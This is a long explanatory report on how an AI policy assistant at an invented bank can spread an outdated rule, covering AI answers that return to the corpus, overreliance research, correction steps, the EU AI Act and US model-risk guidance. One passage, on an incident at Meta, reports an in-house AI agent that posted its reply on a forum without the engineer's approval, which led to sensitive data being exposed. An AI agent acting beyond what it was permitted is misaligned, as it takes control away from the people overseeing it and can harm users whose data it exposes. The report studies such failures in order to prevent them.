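The assistant may also make the cascade harder to break. Cascades rest on little information, so a little more can overturn them. Lecture notes from Ohio State University illustrate this with sudden enthusiasms for oat bran and red wine. At the invented bank, one email from the policy owner about the new £50 limit should be enough to end the cascade, but some staff who read it will ask the assistant to confirm, and the assistant may tell them £100 until someone removes the regional page.

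### Two incidents in March 2026

In March 2026 the press reported two incidents in which an employee of a large technology company followed wrong advice from an AI system. Both concerned technical guidance rather than rules of conduct, but the advice spread in ways similar to those in the gifts example.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that one outage kept shoppers from the checkout, their account details and prices for six hours. Amazon then held a meeting for a "deep dive" into the outages. Rogelberg (2026), also in Fortune, described the meeting as mandatory, citing the Financial Times. A briefing note for the meeting, seen by the Financial Times and quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026),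 described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times also reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. According to CNBC, the executive in charge wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon disputed much of this. It said that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* still repeated the claim that it had. Amazon has since updated its internal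 guidance.

Amazon called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That seems half right. Weak containment explains how far the error spread, but the tool's advice contributed to the error itself. Amazon did not say which outage this was, so it would be wrong to blame the six-hour one on an old wiki page. Even in Amazon's account, though, the incident started the same way as the one at the invented bank, with an employee acting on what an AI system had drawn from an out-of-date page.

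At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to The Information, which first reported the incident from internal messages and an incident report, the agent then posted its reply on the forum without the engineer's approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. Another employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and sensitive company and user data became visible to staff who had no permission to see it.

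The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton added that a footer identified the reply as automated, that the employee knew this, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the incident with "other checks".

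Meta's defence also describes the problem, because the employee had read the label and it made no difference. As Nik Kairinos of the AI safety company RAIDS AI told ITPro, the agent could cause a breach without special access as long as a person trusted it.

Both companies found out quickly because something visibly broke. A wrong answer about a gift limit causes no visible failure, which may be why there seems to be no well-documented public case of a policy assistant misinforming staff about a conduct rule. The closest cases involve customers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps by inventing policy-like answers, and courts, regulators and insurers that make the business pay. Customers who lose money have a reason to complain in public, but a bank that finds 300 unapproved hampers will normally deal with them privately. The lack of public cases is therefore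 weak evidence that these mistakes are rare.

### Answers that return to the corpus

The Meta agent's reply was a forum post. Some companies let their assistants search forums, so a reply like that can become a source for later answers. Write-back happens when an assistant's answer returns to the corpus in a page, email or slide that the assistant later retrieves.

The effect is older than language models. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) recounts that by 2009 Dalby had documented cases in which journalists took false claims from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia later presented those claims as verified because newspapers had printed them.

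At the invented bank, a team leader preparing a Christmas briefing asks the assistant about gifts, copies its outdated answer onto a slide as "Gift limit: £100" and saves the slide to a shared drive. The assistant's corpus now has two passages with the old limit and one with the new. The slide is also more recent than the revised policy, so an assistant that gives more weight to recent documents would rank the slide above the policy.

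A simple model shows how this can build up. It is an illustration and does not describe any real system. Let *f* be the share of passages about gifts that carry the wrong rule. In each round, staff replace a share *w* of those passages with text drafted from the assistant's answers. For each answer, the assistant draws three passages at random and follows the majority. It gets the rule wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3*f*² − 2*f*³. The share of wrong passages in the next round is then

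$$f'=(1-w)f+w(3f^2-2f^3)$$

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives the change in each round:

$$f'-f=w\,f(1-f)(2f-1)$$

The first three factors are positive whenever the corpus contains both rules, so the sign of 2*f* − 1 determines the direction. The error grows if more than half of the passages are wrong and shrinks if fewer than half are. The table assumes that staff replace a fifth of the passages in each round.

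| Wrong passages at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| 40% | 26% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% | 91% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99% |

Write-back can therefore correct errors in a corpus as well as introduce them. For a rule that has stood for years, most passages are presumably right and stray errors fade. The danger is just after a change. On the day the policy owner lowers the limit, one document has the new rule, while every old page, slide and email has the previous one. The invented bank began with one correct passage and one outdated one, exactly at the tipping point, and the team leader's slide made two of the three passages wrong.

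The tipping point depends on the majority rule. If the assistant recognised the current policy whenever it was one of the three passages, it would be wrong only when all three were wrong, which has probability *f*³. This is less than *f* while any correct passage remains, so errors would become rarer from any starting point. How the assistant chooses between passages may matter more than how many of them are wrong.

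The closest real experiment found the same split between good and bad outcomes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents each answer the same question 150 times. Each agent started with a store of ten records, nine of them false. For every answer, it drew eight records at random from its store, then added the answer as a new record. In a first batch of 15 runs, eight ended with mostly true records and seven with mostly false ones. In a larger batch of 220 runs, 173 ended mostly false, 39 mostly true and 8 in between. More capable models did no better, and all 20 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false.

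The agents behaved differently from the illustration in two ways. Some recovered from a store that was 90% false, which a strict majority rule would not allow. Errors could also grow when only one record in ten was false. In that case, switching from random draws to a search by meaning cut the rate of bad endings by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the runs with random draws must have ended badly. The experiment also never removed a record, whereas a bank can delete a page.

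Studies of much larger collections suggest that an organisation might not notice the change. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) repeatedly added AI-written answers to a searchable collection of documents. After ten rounds, text by people made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The share of questions answered correctly stayed about the same, but the top documents had become nearly all right for questions the models got right and nearly all wrong for questions they got wrong. Few answers changed from wrong to right after that.

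Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, also found little outward sign of a problem. When two-thirds of the documents were AI-written, so were about 80% of the top ten results, yet accuracy remained at around 68% to 70%. One reason is that the AI-written documents were right more often than the web pages they were added to. The researchers also had these documents written to rank well in searches, which people don't do when writing a Christmas briefing.

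Search systems may favour AI-written text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) found that this preference comes from training rather than from the search method itself. One search model favoured human-written text at first, but favoured AI-written text after they trained it further on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions. This training is very common, so a bank that buys a search model should probably expect the preference, but it can test for it.

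In most offices, a person handles the assistant's answer before it goes on a slide and will catch some mistakes, but how many is uncertain. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) cites a study of an early ChatGPT in which 52% of its answers to programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked them 39% of the time. Errors about policy may be harder to catch, because employees can't test an interpretation the way programmers can run code.

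Some systems are designed to save their answers for reuse. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) prints the instructions for one, under which a question asked a second time "must hit an existing answer", though the system may not alter the original documents. Reuse saves work and keeps answers consistent, but it would also repeat a wrong first answer. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that records recurring errors in an "Error Book" and uses them to repair its pages. Many of the errors it detects are broken links and malformed references, so it could miss an outdated gift limit on a page with no such faults.

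### Other AI systems that use the answer

Suppose the invented bank also has an AI agent that checks expense claims and gets the current gift limit from the policy assistant. The assistant gives the old limit of £100, so the agent approves the manager's £75 claim for the hamper, which a clerk checking the revised policy would have rejected.

The bank still formally has two separate controls, but the expense check now relies on the same outdated page that produced the mistake it should catch. The correlation in Gorbett and colleagues' formula is therefore 1, meaning that whenever one control fails, the other does too. Two controls that each fail 2% of the time would both fail on 4 cases in 10,000 if they were independent, but here they both fail on 200.

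Agents that keep notes can preserve an error after someone has fixed its source. If the expense agent stores "gift limit: £100" to save time, deleting the regional page will not change its next decision. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes such errors as snowballing, because the system retrieves its stored mistakes in later turns. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains that common filters miss these errors because they check notes for relevance, novelty and recency. If a person graduated in 2012, a note that gives the year as 2015 meets those criteria as well as a correct one.

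People slow the spread of errors without meaning to. A clerk who has approved four £75 hampers in a morning may wonder whether the limit has changed, and may remember the policy owner's email. An expense agent could process every hamper in December without checking the limit again, unless its builders had designed it to do so.

### Fewer arguments and fewer questions

Before the invented bank had an assistant, someone who thought the limit was £100 had a fair chance of meeting someone who thought it was £50. They would argue, and one of them might email compliance. Now both can ask the assistant. It tells them £100, the person who correctly thought it was £50 gives way, and the policy owner never hears about the disagreement.

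Emails to compliance take time to answer, but they are also how policy owners learn what staff believe. Suppose 1 in 20 people who had the wrong limit used to email compliance to confirm it. On average, the first email would come from the twentieth person, and the reply would reveal the problem. If the assistant reduces that rate to 1 in 200, the first email comes on average from the two-hundredth person. The bank can report a 90% drop in queries, but ten times as many people will have acted on the wrong limit before the policy owner hears of it.

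The rates are invented, but a large drop is plausible. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people with access to an AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. Bank of America's fall in help-desk calls is good news if the calls were about passwords. A similar fall in questions about gifts could mean that staff understand the policy better, or that they have stopped doubting a wrong answer.

An AI assistant may even keep a wrong answer because nobody questions it. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a technical support agent, already in use, that reviews the entries it relied on after each conversation. It is instructed to keep an entry if later discussion agrees with it or if people stop discussing the question. This rule makes sense for technical support, where someone whose problem persists will come back. The manager with the hamper has no reason to come back, so an assistant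 following the same rule would keep the £100 entry.

### What a shared source does better

Staff shared errors before the assistant too. At the invented bank, the regional page could have misled staff who read it for themselves, and a team leader with a bad memory can mislead 30 people. The assistant changes the size of the group that shares a mistake, and it also gives the bank better ways of dealing with one.

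Consistent answers have some value apart from their accuracy. If two managers ask different colleagues and only one hears about the new gift limit, one will send a hamper that the other thinks is forbidden, and auditors will treat them differently only because of whom they asked. Relying on a single assistant reduces that unfairness but doesn't remove it, since the assistant can give different answers when the same question is worded differently.

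The log is a bigger advantage. If the invented bank keeps each question with the answer and the passages used to produce it, the policy owner can search for every answer based on the regional page since the revision. Compliance can then write to the people who received those answers and check their gifts. No bank can trace corridor conversations this way. The log also partly replaces the lost emails, because it includes questions from people who would never have written to compliance. But it only helps if someone reads it, whereas an email goes directly to someone who knows the answer.

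With a shared source, the bank can also correct everyone's next answer at once. Suppose scattered errors at the invented bank last 180 days on average, until the next refresher training, and a shared error lasts 30 days before someone fixes it. With 200 people wrong at any time, scattered errors produce 200 × 180, or 36,000, person-days of wrong belief. A shared error affects all 10,000 staff and produces 10,000 × 30, or 300,000, but it happens only 2% of the time, so the average is 6,000. On these figures, the shared source produces one-sixth as many person-days of wrong belief on average, with a 1 in 50 chance of a much worse result.

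The shared source's advantage depends on how quickly staff find the error. If they stop questioning answers and the error takes 300 days to come to light instead of 30, the shared source averages 60,000 days, which is worse than the scattered errors it replaced. A bank that gives up the old warnings needs another way to find mistakes at least as fast.

The copies also stay wrong after someone corrects the source. Deleting the regional page would change the assistant's next answer, unless the assistant found the team leader's slide instead. The expense agent would still have its stored limit, and the colleague would still have the manager's advice. People who are sure the limit is £100 have no reason to ask again.

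## Which checks catch wrong answers

A check catches a wrong answer only if someone can notice the error and has the time, the source and a reason to look. Most policy assistants link to the source under the answer, but they do not provide the time or a reason to check it.

The chances of getting through each stage multiply. Suppose 30% of staff at the invented bank open the source, and 60% of those notice the error:

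$$0.30\times0.60=0.18$$

The link then catches 18% of wrong answers, and staff may act on the other 82%. Persuading twice as many people to open it would raise the figure to 36%. In the hamper case, however, the link opens the forgotten regional page, which does give a limit of £100. If only 5% of readers notice that the page is old, the link catches 1.5% of these errors, or 3% if twice as many people open it.

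### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" serves the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

In the 2021 experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

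When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The forcing functions cut this to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% that people with no AI got right on the same meals. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%), so people must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right.

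People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so a bank that surveyed its staff to choose between designs could easily pick the less safe one.

A 30-second wait would use up most of the 39 seconds that Lloyds reported saving on each search. Asking for the manager's own answer first is quicker. This seems odd when managers are asking because they don't know, but it could help someone who half remembers an email. A manager who types "£50?" and is then told £100 has a reason to contact compliance, and the policy owner can see in the log what staff believed. The few extra seconds seem worth it for questions about gifts to clients, but would be hard to justify for a question about finding a form.

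### Explanations and sources

In early experiments, people followed an AI's wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they gain from it. In its five maze experiments, with 731 people, over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much people were paid.

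In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
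| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the AI gave answers without explanations or sources, people followed the wrong ones more often than the right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but when the answer was wrong, adding an explanation undid much of the benefit.

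Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong and gave sources, people opened one 25% of the time, and 37% of those who did ended up with the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. So people opened a source and ended up with the right answer in about 9% of these cases, half the figure in the invented example, and some of them would have been right anyway. People who opened a source also spent longer on a question, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 for the rest.

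Unlike the regional gifts page, these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) cites a user study in which people found answers with citations significantly more trustworthy than those without. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and concluded that designers often reduce them to "static decorations".

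In everyday use, chatbot answers often give people no link to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges with general-purpose chatbots. Among answers with a checkable claim, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The records don't show whether the other users checked elsewhere.

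An exact quotation beside the answer removes the need to click, which should help with the 30% in the opening example. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button. None of these experiments tested whether quotations help staff catch outdated rules. In the hamper example, the quotation would be accurate, so the bank would also need to show the document's owner and date.

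Wrong answers are easier to notice when their explanations contradict themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people followed such answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. In one contradictory explanation, more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. If the invented bank's search finds both gift limits, the assistant should therefore probably show both passages instead of choosing one.

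Medical studies give more reason for caution about explanations:

- In a randomised study of 457 clinicians described in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), biased AI made diagnoses less accurate by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on images gave the clinicians no significant protection from its errors.
- Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant gain.
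- The form of an explanation matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study of radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning worked best, while lists of possible diagnoses made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Stated uncertainty

An assistant can also show how sure it is. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug, and most also saw a label giving the chatbot's confidence or sources. Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. They rated answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Both differences were small, at 0.15 points, so the confidence label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

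People also disagreed about what the label meant. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, one person took "high confidence" to mean that the system had already checked the answer and that there was no need to check it again.

More detailed uncertainty labels can have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With a diagram that scored each reasoning step, people opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and they also searched the web less. The researchers suggest that people found the diagram clear enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

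Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three measures in an experiment with 400 people: highlighting, a reminder to verify the answer, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice. The table gives the results for questions from a law school admission test, excluding cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

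| Measure | Followed bad advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied | 37% | 42% |

Half of the advice in this experiment was bad. If the highlighting figures applied to 1,000 answers from an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, staff would follow about 4 fewer wrong answers and reject about 137 more right ones. The rise in rejections was not statistically significant, so the 137 could be much smaller, but the example shows why a measure that makes people generally warier may suit an unreliable assistant better than a reliable one.

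None of the three measures significantly improved final accuracy, and in a second task, estimating numbers of objects, none improved the balance of reliance on the AI. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly rejected it than when they had judged it correctly.

A confidence score would be especially unlikely to catch the outdated gift limit. The regional page states £100 plainly, so the score is likely to be high. It may measure how well the answer matches the text, but that text is no longer in force.

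### Passing the question to the policy owner

The assistant can decline to answer and send the question to the policy owner. Shams's experiment, described earlier, showed that such controls can prevent wrong answers, and *From model failure to system harm* describes a method that reduces automation bias by withholding some AI recommendations. Neither tested what staff do after a refusal, when they might wait for the policy owner or guess.

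People who are refused an answer might argue with the assistant. In Biswas and Lin's data, when people were looking for information, refusals were linked more to disputing the answer than to asking for evidence. A manager whose question about a "gift" is refused may reword it, asking about a "hamper" instead, until the assistant answers. When the assistant refuses, it should therefore at least pass the question on and say when a reply will come.

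The assistant can pass on only as many questions as the policy owners have time to answer. If staff at the hypothetical bank ask 5,000 questions a month and the assistant passes on 4% of them, the owners receive 200. At 15 minutes each, those take 50 hours to answer.

How the assistant chooses which questions to pass to compliance matters more than how many it passes on. If it passes on only those the model is unsure about, it will miss the one about the hamper, because the search found a page that seems to answer it. A fixed rule to send compliance every question about gifts to public officials would work whatever the search found. To apply the rule, the assistant would first need to ask, "Does your client work for a government or public body?" The manager can reply in a few seconds, and their answer supplies the fact they didn't think to mention.

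### Warnings and training

Many assistants carry a warning that they can make mistakes, perhaps because one is easy to add. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After choosing a diagnosis, each student saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the alternative diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

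Warnings might still work despite this result. The students rarely took the advice anyway, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it, and the statistical uncertainty was large. The reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment did better on the law school questions. It was also more specific, telling people to adapt the answer because the AI might not know their context. However, Bo and colleagues note that people can learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

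In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A bank could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "This assistant sometimes misses the rules for public officials", if its own tests confirmed this.

Some evidence supports training. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop judged AI answers more accurately. After accepting a vaguely worded prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other students. A manager with that habit might tell the assistant who the client is. But the physicians in the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, so a bank shouldn't expect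 a short course to make staff reliable checkers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so results from a classroom or clinic may not hold in a bank.

### Checking the documents and the answers

Most of these measures rely on a busy employee noticing a problem that the bank could have removed. Blanchard and colleagues mention that organisations can ground answers in verified documents, or have people review some answers before users see them. Their review concentrates on how users respond, though, and no one seems to have run a field trial of the checks below in a policy assistant. Some of the checks have indirect support, and others are based only on common sense.

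**Keeping one version in force** is the best-supported check. In Shams's test, labels for status and year nearly doubled how often the search ranked the right document first. Labels don't help with copies nobody knows about, so when a rule changes, the policy owner should also search the whole corpus for the old wording. At the invented bank, a search for the old £100 sentence would have found the regional page on the first day.

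An organisation can **give each document an expiry date**, say 12 months away, after which the assistant stops using it unless its owner renews it. The regional page would have expired long ago. For a corpus of 13,000 articles, like the one at Lloyds, a ten-minute review of each would take nearly 2,200 hours a year, more than one full-time job. Owners may also renew pages without reading them. The advantage is that staff will complain if an expired page leaves them without an answer, but they probably won't if an outdated page gives them a wrong one.

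Restricting the assistant to a list of approved sources is a safer way to keep its own text out of the corpus than labelling AI-written text. If a team leader reads the assistant's answer and types "Gift limit: £100" on a slide, nothing on the slide shows where the figure came from. With an approved list, the assistant never searches the shared drive where the slide is stored. However, more questions go unanswered, and the Stanford study of legal tools shows that a narrow, professionally written corpus doesn't prevent wrong answers by itself.

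**Policy owners can approve some answers.** For frequent or risky questions, the owner writes the answer and the assistant returns it word for word. This is the only measure here that can settle whether a charity donation counts as a gift, because someone with authority has made the decision. An approved answer can go out of date, so the bank should withdraw it automatically when its policy changes. The assistant may also match a question to the wrong approved answer.

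The bank regularly asks the assistant test questions with known answers, and a program compares the results. If the assistant gives the old gift limit for 30% of wordings, a single question misses the error 70% of the time. Ten independent wordings would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). In practice, similar wordings will often succeed or fail together, so the questions should cover varied cases, such as hampers, lunches, councillors and regional offices. The tests will still miss any problem that nobody thought to ask about.

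The log can help trace who received a wrong answer and show where staff may be checking too little. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports an experiment in which people who relied heavily on planted errors often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading, according to a summary by Blanchard and colleagues. A bank that logs copying and opened links could look for similar patterns, although copying a correct answer is harmless.

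### Correcting the gifts answer

Suppose the invented bank's new gift limit took effect on 1 September 2026, and on 1 December a planted question about a £75 hamper gets the answer that no approval is needed. The bank then has to fix the assistant and find the people who acted on its answers.

1. **Stop the wrong answer.** Within the hour, the policy owner puts an approved answer in place for all questions about gifts. It gives the £50 limit and the rule on public officials. This comes first because finding the cause may take days, and December is when staff send hampers.
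2. **Find the source and its copies.** The log shows that the answer came from the regional page. The bank removes the page from both the corpus and the website, since staff can still read it there. A search for the old wording finds the team leader's slide. The bank also clears the £100 limit stored by the expense agent.
3. **Test again.** The policy owner asks about gifts in 20 different ways. The answers now give £50, and the assistant asks whether the client is a public official.
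4. **Find who received it.** The bank searches the log for every answer that used the regional page, the slide or another copy. Searching for "£100" would miss answers such as "Yes, you can send the hamper." It finds 310 wrong answers, given to 260 people.
5. **Tell them.** Each person receives their original question, the correct rule and a request to report any gift over £50, or any gift to a public official, since 1 September. The message promises that nobody who followed the answer in good faith and reports the gift now will face discipline for breaking the limit. Without that promise, some people would have a good reason to keep quiet.
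6. **Look for everyone else.** Expense records show 95 gifts worth more than £50 and up to £100 since the change. People who had received the wrong answer gave 60 of them. The other 35 came from people who had never asked the assistant, so messages based on the log alone would have missed more than a third. The bank also checks cheaper gifts to public officials and sends the correct limit to all staff.
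7. **Deal with the gifts.** Compliance reviews each one and records what happened. It sends those involving public officials to the legal team, because a promise about internal discipline cannot excuse bribery.

These numbers are invented, but the expense search is worth doing in any real case, because staff pass answers on to colleagues. The bank also needs to have kept the log. If it deletes questions after 30 days, it can't contact anyone who asked in September or October.

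Staff may stop asking questions if they think compliance will use the log against them. Some people in the *CHOIR* study valued a chatbot because they could ask questions privately. The bank should therefore explain, before anything goes wrong, what it logs and how it will use those records.

The messages could also improve how staff use the assistant, since they supply the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed before they would distrust a bad adviser. But staff may lose too much trust. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale when people learned that an answer was wrong, and rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. The message should therefore explain that the problem was an old page about gifts, so that staff don't stop using the assistant to find their leave allowance.

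### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

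Knowing that an assistant can be wrong is only a modest safeguard, since general warnings did little to change people's behaviour in the trials above. Being able to override an answer matters more, but someone who doesn't know that the gift limit has changed won't override an answer that gives the old one.

Article 14 normally wouldn't cover a policy assistant, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists areas of high-risk use, including recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. Answering a manager's question about the gift limit isn't one of these. Article 14 could apply if the bank used the same system to judge employees, for example by scoring their conduct from the questions they ask. That is another reason to use the log for correcting answers and keep it out of performance reviews.

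The rules for Annex III systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

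## Whether bank supervisors' definition of a model covers a policy assistant

Banks were dealing with systems that can be wrong long before the AI Act. Their supervisors, the public bodies that check whether banks are safe and well managed, expect them to test and monitor their models. Whether that includes a policy assistant depends largely on how each supervisor defines a model, and definitions differ among supervisors in the United States, Britain, Canada and Singapore.

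### Why banks manage model risk

A bank uses models to estimate things it can't look up, such as how many borrowers will stop paying. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of mortgages. Its model estimates that 1% will default in a year and that the bank will lose a fifth of the money on each, so the expected loss is £20 million. If the true rate is 2%, the loss is £40 million, and the bank has charged too little for the risk on every mortgage. This is a correlated error, as in the hamper case, but far more money is at stake.

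Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Model risk management is the practices a financial firm uses to list, test, approve, monitor and limit its models.

American supervisors first issued guidance on particular kinds of model. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued guidance on models in general, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

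SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to validate each one by assessing whether it works as intended and where its limits lie. Validators were to be independent of the model's developers and users. Banks were also to review each model at least once a year. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require community banks to perform a full validation every year, so some small banks may have read it that way.

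### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. In a news release, the OCC (2026) described the change as part of its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden" on banks.

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory and turns input data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules without such theory. Model risk is the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. These consequences can come from decisions based on a model's output.

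How much oversight a model needs depends partly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it by the size of the portfolio the model covers. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for and how important that is. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to record that it exists, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

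No portfolio depends on the answer to the hamper question, so its exposure looks small. Its purpose matters more, because the agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier, and a British bank would rely on procedures such as its gifts policy to defend itself against a bribery charge. Materiality can therefore differ between two questions put to the same assistant. A bank that rated the whole system by its most common question, probably one about leave, would rate it too low for questions about gifts.

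The agencies also warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if people misuse it. For example, the invented bank's assistant could quote the current gifts policy accurately and still mislead a manager who asked whether a charity donation counts as a gift and treated the reply as a ruling.

Banks should consider model risk in aggregate as well as one model at a time. Aggregate risk comes from models that depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods, so that one fault can affect several at once. At the invented bank, for example, the policy assistant and the expense agent both relied on the old £100 limit.

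Sound practice also includes effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. At the invented bank, a data scientist might be independent but know nothing about the gift rules, while the colleague who remembers the £50 limit has no power to change the assistant.

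The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. b1BANK, which built its own small language model to answer policy questions, has $8.2 billion in assets.

Even large banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

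Footnote 3 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks responsible for them, since a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

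### The American definition applied to a policy assistant

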